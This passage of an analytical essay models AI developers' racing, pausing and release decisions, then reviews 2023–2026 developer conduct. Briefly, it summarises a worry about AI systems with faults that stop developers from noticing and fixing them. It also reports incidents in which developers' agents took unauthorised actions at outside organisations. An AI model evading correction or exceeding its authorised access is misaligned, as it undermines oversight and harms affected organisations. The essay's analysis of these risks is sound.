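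Other rivals may want something they can't get by stopping, such as power or the fame of a discovery. A company with huge commitments to its suppliers may not be able to afford to stop, or a government may forbid it from stopping.

A laboratory that races only to keep the technology out of more dangerous hands would stop as soon as it learned that its rival had stopped for good, since it would have nobody left to beat. But until one of them stops, its rival cannot distinguish it from a laboratory that will never stop, because both kinds of laboratory race.

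Doubts about what a rival believes can be less harmful than doubts about what it will do. Suppose a firm is sure that its rival is rational, but knows that the rival thinks the firm is crazy. The rival won't stop voluntarily, so the two can't stop together. But the confident firm can stop first, and the rival will stop too once it finds out, whatever it believed before. At a detection rate of 0.5, stopping first is worth 3.24 to the confident firm, compared with 1.18 from racing. With only two firms, one that is confident enough can therefore end the race even if its rival doesn't trust it.

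That argument assumes that news of a stop is always true. In practice, a developer may worry that its rival will announce a stop and continue in secret. The model does not include false announcements, so we cannot use it to work out how reliable an inspection would need to be.

### More firms, restarts and learning

Fudenberg and Koh extend the ceiling to more than two firms but calculate the thresholds for p only for two. Adding firms would probably make doubt much more damaging, because a single firm that never stops keeps everyone in danger. As a rough guide, we can treat a firm's four rivals as one rival that is rational only if all four are. If their types were independent, each would have to be about 54% likely to be rational for the group to reach 8.7%, and about 65% likely for it to reach 17.4%.

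The danger may also depend on how many firms are developing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in the July version that if each active firm adds to the hazard, a firm that stops makes the race safer for the others and might encourage them to continue longer. Stopping first would then be less attractive than in the example.

Real developers can also resume work after a pause. Firms are then no longer guaranteed to stop by the ceiling, because the backward reasoning depends on each stop being permanent. According to Fudenberg and Koh, threats to resume could sustain a race past the ceiling or support a stop well before it. A firm that doubts its rival's rationality could stop briefly to see whether the rival followed, and lose much less than 0.44 if it did not. But the rival would have less reason to respond to a stop that might last only a few weeks.

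Finally, these firms learn about each other only from whether and when they stop racing. If p, the probability that a rival is rational, is 5%, rational firms race just as crazy ones do, so a firm learns nothing about its rival's type from seeing it race. At higher values of p, a rival that keeps racing for a long time is more likely to be crazy. Suppose p starts at 50%, and a rational rival would have stopped by now with a probability of 80%. A firm that sees its rival still racing should lower p to about 17%.

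Developers have evidence about each other, such as how much a rival spends on safety and whether it has ever delayed a profitable launch. A rational developer that wants everyone to stop has a reason to provide such evidence. But a developer that intends never to stop also wants to appear willing to, because it earns more if its rivals stop. The evidence is convincing only if providing it would cost such a developer more than it could gain by misleading its rivals.

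## How each departure changes the choice between openness and secrecy

In the three-firm example, the firms stood at 10, 9 and 4, and each wanted the largest possible lead over its best rival. The leader kept its system closed and the last firm opened its own. A firm that misjudges the risk, has a different goal or distrusts its rivals may choose differently. It may also make a different choice about its weights than about its findings, safety research or internal capability.

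### A leader that underrates its rivals

Suppose the leader has a lead of 1 and would gain 1 by opening its system. It thinks its rivals lack the skill to use its work and would each gain only 0.5, so it expects its lead to grow to 1.5 and opens the system. Each rival actually gains 1.5, and the lead falls to 0.5.

Other kinds of overconfidence either don't affect this choice or have the opposite effect. In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, a firm's own position does not affect whether it opens. A leader that thinks it is at 13 when it is at 10 still expects to lose 0.5 by opening, so it stays closed. A firm with too much faith in its own staff may be too secretive. If the last firm thinks outsiders would add 0.3 to its work, when they would add 1, it expects opening to widen its gap to the leader from 6 to 6.2. It stays closed, although opening would have cut the gap to 5.5. So to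 predict whether an overconfident developer will be too open or too secretive, we need to know what it is overconfident about.

A firm that underestimates the danger may also keep safety research secret. In an earlier example, a firm gained 5 by giving a safety method to a rival whose system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the firm believed that chance was 2%, it would expect to gain only 1, and would keep the method to itself if sharing it cost 3 in lost sales.

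When firms decide whether to disclose their internal capability, opposite errors about the hazard can lead to the same choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms facing a hazard of 0.8 can keep to a slow pace only if each can hide its newest systems for no longer than 0.35 units of time. A firm that underestimates the hazard at 0.45 thinks slow development can't last, however quickly the firms observe each other, while one that overestimates it at 1.1 thinks slow development can last even if they observe each other slowly. Neither firm sees any point in a disclosure rule, though such a rule might keep them from racing.

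### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A developer can later release something it wrongly withheld, but it can't take back something it wrongly released. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI laboratories should allow for this asymmetry when they are very unsure of the consequences.

Suppose the leader in our example thinks there is a 60% chance that opening would give each rival 0.5 and a 40% chance that it would give each 1.5. Its lead would grow by 0.5 in the first case and shrink by 0.5 in the second, so opening now is worth 0.1 on average. If a trial with a few outside users could show which case is true, the leader could open only in the first case and expect to gain 0.3. It should run the trial unless the delay would reduce that gain by more than 0.2. An overconfident leader skips the trial because it thinks it already knows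 which case is true.

Releasing weights is the hardest disclosure to reverse, since anyone with a copy can go on using them. Rivals can't unlearn a published finding either, though it may lose its value as the field moves on. A developer that reports its internal capabilities every month can stop, and its old figures soon go out of date. Safety research can't be taken back once published either, but this is a drawback only if the methods it describes also make systems more capable.

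Some harms of secrecy are permanent too. People who die while a useful system is kept secret gain nothing from its later release, and a safety method may come too late if its inventor publishes it only after a rival's accident.

When several developers have similar systems, the most optimistic one can release the weights for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse. Because secrecy is reversible, they also face the decision repeatedly. In the earlier example, five developers had a 58% chance of taking a harmful step. If that step were a release, and they made new, independent estimates every year, the chance that at least one would release the weights within three years would be 93%. Real developers would probably repeat some of their earlier errors, which would lower the figure, but a group that keeps reconsidering a release still needs a stricter test than one that decides once.

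### Training advanced systems in secret

Secrecy can also keep a developer from finding out that it is wrong. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guessed that companies usually announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to hide artificial general intelligence for longer, for fear of a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a forced shutdown, and to use it in the meantime to speed up their own research.

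Under such secrecy, a few dozen people might check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their concerns to act on. Kokotajlo thinks that group would want to believe it had not taken a huge risk. He worries most about faults that lead a system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them, because even one such fault could be catastrophic in a very capable system. He also fears that control of such a system would give these few people enormous power.

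A rough calculation shows how much outside critics might help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fatal flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of spotting it. Thirty insiders would miss the flaw 74% of the time, so the chance of an undetected flaw is 7.4%. Adding 300 outsiders would cut this to about 0.4%. Including them would make a catastrophe less likely unless it added more than 7 percentage points of risk in other ways, such as by speeding up rivals. But the outsiders would not help if they all relied on the same faulty test as the insiders.

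Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish how capable their internal systems are, explain in public why they think the systems are safe, let staff criticise that explanation, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the systems. He doesn't want companies to release the weights.

The most serious objection is that this would help rivals catch up. He once opposed openness for that reason, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects foreign governments to learn the secrets by spying, as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. One commenter on his essay replied that American companies don't spy on each other that well. Published results and model access would show rival companies which research direction works, help them raise money, and let them train their own systems on the leader's outputs.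 Another commenter said the companies that keep their secrets best may also be the most careful, in which case a transparency rule would mostly help the reckless ones.

Whether disclosure would speed up rivals depends largely on whether they are already racing as hard as they can. Kokotajlo judges that they are, but he gives no measurements and says he is not confident in his conclusions. In Gan's model, racing laboratories spend only half their computing power on capability research, so they could go faster if alarming news prompted them to. But people in the industry may already know roughly what the leader has, in which case the public and governments would learn more from disclosure than rivals would.

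Misuse is a weaker objection to this plan. Laboratories have been reluctant to give academics versions of their models without safeguards, but they could monitor ten thousand known researchers much more easily than the public. The commenter who raised the problem accepted that monitoring could work well, especially if people also checked a small sample of conversations. Help with biological weapons would still be a concern.

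The risk of theft is a good reason to guard a model's weights, but a weaker reason to hide its capabilities. Thieves might use a published capability score to choose which company to target, but a government able to steal the weights could probably discover the score as well. Fear of theft can also make the original problem worse, because every outside expert might leak information. Kokotajlo expects officials to call in few experts for this reason.

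The objections therefore leave a reasonable case for disclosing capabilities and safety arguments, but a much weaker one for disclosing methods. They also help explain why few companies would voluntarily disclose even their capabilities and safety arguments. An overconfident developer has even less reason to invite critics, because it expects to learn nothing from them.

### A developer that wants everyone to progress

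Now suppose a developer cares about the total progress of all firms, less the harm it expects from misuse. Its position in the race no longer matters in itself. If δ is its own gain from opening, Δ the gain of each rival j, and m the misuse loss it foresees, all in the same units, it opens when

$$\delta_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_{ij} > m_i$$

Opening the leader's system would add 4 to total progress, and opening the last firm's would add 2. If either release would cause a misuse loss of 3, the leader opens its system and the last firm keeps its own closed, the opposite of what two firms seeking the largest lead would do.

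A more capable system may also be easier to misuse. If the loss were 5 for the leader's system and 1 for the last firm's, the leader would stay closed and the last firm would open, as in the original example. We therefore can't tell from this pattern whether the firms want to win or to do good.

Faster progress may itself be dangerous, which matters most for research findings. Suppose the developer thinks each unit of progress brings 0.5 of expected harm by leaving less time for safety work. The leader's total benefit of 4 then shrinks to 2. If the developer put the harm above 1 per unit, its concern for everyone would lead it to publish no findings about capabilities.

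A developer that wants power is likely to be secretive whatever its rank. Suppose the firm in last place counts each unit of its best rival's progress as three times as important as a unit of its own. If openness would gain it 1 unit and its best rival 0.5, it would count the rival's gain as a loss of 1.5 and stay closed.

A developer that wants to prevent a catastrophe will share safety research even when this helps a rival win. In the earlier example, two laboratories have an even chance of finishing first, and the first laboratory's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe while its rival's carries a 30% risk. Suppose the first laboratory has a method that would halve its rival's risk but raise the rival's chance of finishing first to 70%. Sharing it lowers the overall risk from 20% to 13.5%, so a laboratory that only wants to avoid catastrophe shares it. But if the laboratory would earn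 100 from winning safely, sharing also lowers its expected profit from 45 to 27, so a laboratory that wants profit keeps the method secret.

The same concern gives a developer a reason to disclose its internal capabilities, so that critics and governments can respond. But if it thinks its rivals are more dangerous than it is and would work faster if they knew, it will keep those capabilities secret.

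### Researchers who want credit

A company's researchers may want recognition, whatever the company wants. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that scientists generally expect one another to share their results, and philosophers have tried to explain why people competing for credit would share them.

*Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (Strevens 2017) starts from the rule that the first team to make a discovery gets all the credit. This gives each team a reason to publish a finished discovery quickly but hide anything that might help others make the discovery first. Strevens argues that scientists would still be better off if everyone shared, so they should be willing to sign a contract that requires sharing.

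For example, suppose each of two teams has a 50% chance of ever making a discovery, and sharing would raise this to 70% without changing which team is more likely to be first. The chance that at least one team succeeds would rise from 75% to 91%, and each team's chance of getting the credit would rise from 37.5% to 45.5%. But either team would do even better by reading the other's notes and hiding its own, so they need a contract.

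Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, shows that scientists may share their results without a norm that requires it if they can claim credit for each step. In his model, a project has several stages, and each takes a random amount of time. A scientist who finishes a stage can either publish the result, which earns credit but lets everyone start on the next stage, or hide it and start on the next stage alone.

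Take two equally fast scientists and two equally hard stages, and suppose each knows when the other has finished one. The first to complete stage one can publish it, which gives her the credit for that stage and an even chance of winning the next. If she hides it, she has an even chance of completing stage two before her rival completes stage one, and she would then get all the credit. Otherwise, her rival publishes stage one, and they compete for stage two on equal terms. Her expected credit is:

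| Credit for stages one and two | Publish | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 24 | 20 |
| 8 and 24 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 and 30 | 17 | 23.5 |

In this case, she publishes as long as stage two earns no more than twice the credit of stage one. Heesen proves that for any number of scientists and stages, they all publish everything they complete if

$$c_j\lambda_{ij}\ge c_{j'}\lambda_{ij'}$$

for every scientist i and every stage j that comes before a stage j′. Here c is the credit for a stage and λ the speed at which the scientist completes it. In other words, early stages must earn at least as much credit for the time they take as later ones do.

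This condition probably fails for companies racing to build advanced AI, because most of the money comes from a finished system that customers can use. A company is then in the position of the scientist in the last row, and should hide its early results. Heesen acknowledges that whoever finishes the last stage of a project may get an especially large share of the credit, and that scientists may hide their results in such cases. Even in ordinary science, publishing early can help rivals. Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one, partly because their paper had spurred on other teams.

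In such a race, the leader might also refuse to sign Strevens's contract. In the three-firm example, the leader's findings would help its rivals more than outsiders' contributions would help the leader, so its chance of winning would probably fall if everyone shared. A contract that covered only safety research would be easier to accept, since such research usually has less effect on who wins.

Researchers inside the company can still be like the scientist in the first row, because each paper helps their careers whether or not the company wins. A profit-maximising company still weighs the saving in pay against the help to rivals, so it publishes more than is most profitable only if researchers control what goes out or managers share the researchers' values.

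A company could try to give researchers credit without helping its rivals. Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A researcher could later use the time stamp to prove she made the finding first, though a private record would do little for her reputation until then.

### A rival that may never stop

A developer that fears an unstoppable rival has an extra reason to hide its weights and findings. If the last firm in our example opened its system, it would narrow its gap to the leader by 0.5, but it would also move the leader from 10 to 10.5. If the leader were going to stop at 12, it would only get there sooner, but if it will never stop, every later danger also arrives sooner. The last firm keeps its system closed if it thinks this extra danger outweighs the 0.5 it gains.

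Sharing safety research may be more worthwhile with such a rival. Suppose the rival's system has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a firm worth 100 without a catastrophe and nothing with one has a method that halves this risk. If the rival uses the method, the firm's expected value rises from 40 to 70. But a rival that ignores danger may ignore safety methods too. If the chance that it would use this one is only one in four, the expected gain from sharing falls from 30 to 7.5.

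A developer can also gain by proving that it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop travels equally fast whichever firm stops. Suppose instead that one firm can speed up news of its own stop, for example by inviting inspectors, and that it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is rational. If the rival would take two units of time on average to learn of the stop, stopping first is worth 0.99 to the firm and racing is worth 1.18. If the firm could prove its stop immediately, stopping first would be worth 1.67, so it would stop. A rational rival would then stop too, even though it had revealed nothing about itself.

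This one-sided proof doesn't lead both firms to wait for each other, as faster news can, because the firm learns nothing more about its rival and so has no new reason to wait. It also works where one-sided disclosure of capability failed, because a firm that has stopped for good does not need to catch its rival cheating. But if the firm thought its rival was less than about 5% likely to be rational, even instant proof would not make stopping worthwhile.

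Proving that work has stopped may be difficult. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research appears harder to detect than the activities that earlier agreements restricted. Chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The paper's suggestions include secure whistleblower channels and staff interviews, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to conduct.

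Inspection may also reveal what the developer wants to hide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. In the three-firm example, if inspectors leaked a third of what the leader would give away by opening its system, the second firm would gain 0.5 and the leader's lead would halve. Opening the whole system would reduce the lead by the same amount, because outsiders' contributions would offset part of the loss.

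The developer might therefore show inspectors that its computers are idle without showing them its code or test results. It may have another reason to hide its progress. Roussel and colleagues describe knowing too much about a rival's progress as an information hazard, because it can lead players to skimp on safety.

A rival must also believe that the stop will last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem for the United States, which might want to convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper points out that an aggressive state could make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it if the gain exceeded the penalty. Similarly, a $5 billion penalty for resuming work would not make a developer's promise convincing if resuming could bring in $50 billion. Selling its chips would be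 more convincing, unless the developer could easily buy more.

### The predictions compared

The table gives the direction each account predicts and the condition for it. M marks a result restated from a published model, and I marks an inference from the arguments and examples above. Only two cells are marked M, so most of these predictions have less support than the models behind them.

| Developer | Weights | Findings | Safety research | Internal capability |
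|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, as in the baseline | Open if its own gain exceeds its best rival's (M) | Open early; closed once rivals would gain too much (I) | Open if a safer rival is worth more to it than the sales it loses (I) | Hidden, though it may support a rule that makes every rival disclose (I) |
| Misjudges the risk or its rivals | More open if it underrates misuse or what rivals gain (I) | More closed if it underrates outsiders' contributions (I) | More closed if it underrates the danger from rivals (I) | Hidden if it sees no need for critics or for mutual restraint (I) |
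| Wants total progress without misuse | Open if everyone's gains exceed the misuse loss it foresees (I) | Open unless faster progress does more harm than good (I) | Open, even at the cost of winning (I) | Open unless the news would speed up more dangerous rivals (I) |
| Employs researchers who want credit | More open if a release builds their reputations and they control it (I) | Open if early stages earn enough credit for the time they take (M) | More open, since papers earn credit and seldom decide who wins (I) | Little change, since capability reports earn researchers little credit (I) |
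| Fears a rival that never stops | More closed if the rival could use them to advance (I) | More closed, even for a firm far behind (I) | More open if the rival is likely to use the method (I) | Proves its own stop if the news is fast and the rival may be rational; hides the rest (I) |

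## What AI developers have done

Between 2023 and the end of 2026, AI developers promised to pause, kept or weakened those promises, and several times stopped training and started again. Most of this restraint has more than one possible explanation. A company may slow down to protect its profit, because it fears lawsuits, wants a good reputation, hopes to avoid or shape regulation, or is about to sell shares. It may also be sincerely worried. Which profit motive was at work matters less than whether concern for the public made a developer give up more than profit alone would justify.

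### Do developers slow down when the risk looks high?

We would expect a profit-maximiser that understands the hazard to slow down when the danger to its own future outweighs what its rivals would gain. Its pauses would be short and cost it little money, unless its rivals paused too. A developer that underrates the hazard would carry on until something went wrong. One that cares about the public would accept larger losses, although it may race if it thinks its rivals are more dangerous. A developer that distrusts its rivals would offer to slow down if they do, and keep going in the meantime.

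Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

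A developer that doubts its rivals would reason this way, but so would one that wants profit. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when the dangerous capabilities seemed far off, and much harder once they were close. A coming share sale may also have played a part, since a company about to sell shares has a legal reason to withdraw a promise it might break. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, a little over three months after the change, that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a sale. We can mostly rule out reputation as the motive, because weakening a famous safety promise was bad publicity, but the evidence doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

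OpenAI's first pause followed two events in the summer of 2026: a July security incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests of an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

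The delays were short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than four weeks after its warning.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and its policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. So OpenAI kept a promise of the kind that Anthropic had dropped. It also had good selfish reasons to keep it. A security failure that reaches another company invites lawsuits, frightens customers and attracts regulators, and breaking its published policy soon afterwards would have made all three worse. OpenAI stressed to reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the July incident (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). But in its own statement, OpenAI lists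 the incident first among its reasons and describes stopping some work immediately after it.

A second containment failure, on September 20, led OpenAI to pause training and much of the internal use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, ending on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in internal safety tests.

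Shelving a product probably costs more than an 11-day pause, but it is not clear evidence of concern for the public, because a company can also lose a lot of money by selling business customers an unreliable system. A coming share sale explains little here, because OpenAI had already decided not to go public in 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) links that decision to OpenAI's safety work, while Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* attributes it to a wish to see how the market received Anthropic. Liability, reputation, fear of regulation and sincere concern all remain possible motives.

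### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that, after security incidents of its own, it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. This pause, its first, was partial and is hard to distinguish from ordinary damage control.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following.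 Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that general releases of new frontier models were on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

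Whether a profit-maximiser would have done the same depends on how much the delay costs. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its revenue for six weeks, the cost would be about $0.8 billion, based on revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The company was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so the delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed the company by 0.04 percentage points. If Anthropic instead lost its place among the leaders and a fifth of its value, the delay would have to lower that chance by 20 percentage points. The larger loss is conceivable, since Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. But nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth, and the effects will not be visible until well into 2027.

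No incident caused the delay, so Anthropic was not just waiting for something to go wrong. Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, that Anthropic would not slow the frontier alone, now looks slightly too pessimistic. Anthropic also seems to have done more than its weakened promise required, since Amodei doubts that any American developer has a long lead.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale on November 19 and announced the delay 11 days later. A company that only wanted to impress investors with its caution would have announced the delay before the sale. But pre-training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the sale and announced it only afterwards, when the news could no longer lower the offer price. The date of the decision would help settle this.

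Reputation remains a strong alternative explanation. In the same essay, Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and said those companies then became more interested in the practice. Caution can be profitable if it attracts scarce staff. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

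### Calls for everyone to slow down

A developer loses almost nothing by voicing support for a slowdown that binds its rivals. Nearly every account of developers' motives therefore predicts that they will voice such support, unless they see little danger in AI.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. In Fudenberg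 and Koh's models, such beliefs can determine whether firms stop.

Many signatories had a lot of money at stake. After the share sale, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). People with that much to lose from a slowdown are probably sincere when they ask for one. But the letter asked only for the means to slow down, and signing it didn't oblige anyone to use them.

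On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His view fits a developer that sees less danger in the race than its rivals do, or one that is behind and wants to catch up.

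The White House Accord followed on September 29. It had no penalties, so a company could sign it without giving up anything it valued. In Gan's model, its audits do not remove the incentive to race. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

On November 30, the day he announced the delay, Amodei called for a law that would allow the authorities to block training or releases, and would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a similar wait on itself, but only for 14 days, so it wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as it does alone. A developer that fears both the hazard and falling behind its competitors should behave roughly this way. The ratio gives a rough idea of how much competition limits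 the developer's caution, but it doesn't show whether the developer fears for its profits or for the public.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal hours later. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

Critics suspect that the companies want rules in order to keep out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. But according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, states could set stricter rules, and companies that obeyed it could still be sued. A company that mainly wanted to shield itself would probably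 ask for one national standard and protection from lawsuits. Still, the critics have a point, because the plan could hurt a young company just as it was catching up with the leaders.

### Did they know the risks?

The rational-developer assumption requires that developers know the hazard. If they do, their estimates of it should be right on average, and they should have made those estimates before anything goes wrong. A developer that underestimates the hazard should be surprised repeatedly, mostly by bad outcomes. Explanations based on other aims or on distrust of rivals don't predict either pattern, because they differ from the rational-developer account only in what a developer wants or expects of others, not in how well it knows the hazard.

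Developers knew that catastrophe was possible. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. But the filing is weak evidence of what the company believes. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company that leaves one out may face a lawsuit, so it has a reason to mention even risks it considers remote. The filing's warning also gives no probability that could later prove too high or too low.

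Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on what developers do, and criticises people who treat it as a single probability, a roll of "grim cosmic dice". This is compatible with the models, most of which let the hazard vary with speed or safety work. But a developer still has to estimate the danger at each speed, and Anthropic could be wrong about that.

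The incidents of 2026 provide better evidence because their dates are known. The Hugging Face incident happened on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had been involved in three incidents at other organisations, the first of them in April. So OpenAI took about a week to connect the incident with its own work, and Anthropic took up to three months to make its incidents public. Anthropic may have known about its incidents and still been investigating them for part of that time.

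According to its August statement, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on large training runs and internal use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. After the July incident, which arose during a cyber evaluation, it extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability. OpenAI seems to have misjudged the risk and later corrected the mistake. But it identified Astra's possible danger before releasing the model, so its tests worked better for a new product than its monitoring had for its own research.

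The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. During the September pause, its own testers had found other flaws that it had not known about.

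These incidents make it hard to believe that developers have perfect knowledge, at least about security, but they don't prove that developers were biased. If a company correctly gives each of 20 independent safeguards a 5% chance of failing, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails, and outsiders hear about the failure but not about the safeguards that held. A profit-maximiser may also choose to remain partly ignorant if investigating would cost more than it stands to gain. To distinguish bad luck and rational ignorance from optimism, we would need the company's estimates from before the incidents. The test results and capability levels that OpenAI and Anthropic have published describe what a model can do, not how likely something is to go wrong.

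### Do leaders close and followers open?

In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, a leading developer keeps its weights private, a follower far behind releases them, and a follower that catches up stops releasing them. A developer with aims other than profit might ignore whether it is ahead or behind. It may release too much if it underestimates the risk of misuse, or too little if it fears a rival that never stops.

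The French company Mistral fits the model well. It released the weights of its first model in September 2023. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which it ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models available through an online service, and kept the weights to itself. In December 2025, when it was further behind the leading developers, it released the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large 3. However, the need for revenue could also explain why it kept the weights of Mistral Large, and its reputation for openness could explain the later release.

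Meta fits less neatly. It let most companies use its Llama 2 model freely in July 2023 and continued to release weights up to Llama 4 in 2025. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because of the risks of very advanced AI. In April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, as Axios reported. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the American government to lower barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times.

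Meta was still behind the leaders when it closed its best model, so its position alone does not explain the decision. It may have expected its work to become useful to rivals, or it may have wanted to sell the model. A company worried about misuse and liability would also release some models and hold others back, so the evidence doesn't show whether Meta acted for safety or profit. An initial share sale can't be the reason, because Meta has been a public company since 2012. Its campaign for fewer barriers suggests it was not trying to please regulators either.

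Chinese developers have mostly stayed open. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, whose weights anyone could download, and it has kept releasing open weights with its V4 models. Xiaomi, which earns most of its money from phones, cars and other devices, released the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim that the model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines test results, and that this put it ahead of every other open model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model at the time, scored 58. VentureBeat put the score of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 39.

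We would expect all this of followers, but there are other possible explanations. Xiaomi can make money from devices that use its models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that openness earned respect and helped attract talented people, which is the recruitment motive that Bostrom described. Chinese companies may also lack the chips they would need to serve foreign customers themselves. None of them has yet led the world, so we have not seen whether they would stay open if they did.

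Open models are only about four months behind closed ones, according to the latest estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak. That gap is small enough for open models to take customers. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, they handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The leader therefore has much more to lose than the followers by releasing its weights.

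### How far ahead are internal systems, and who reveals it?

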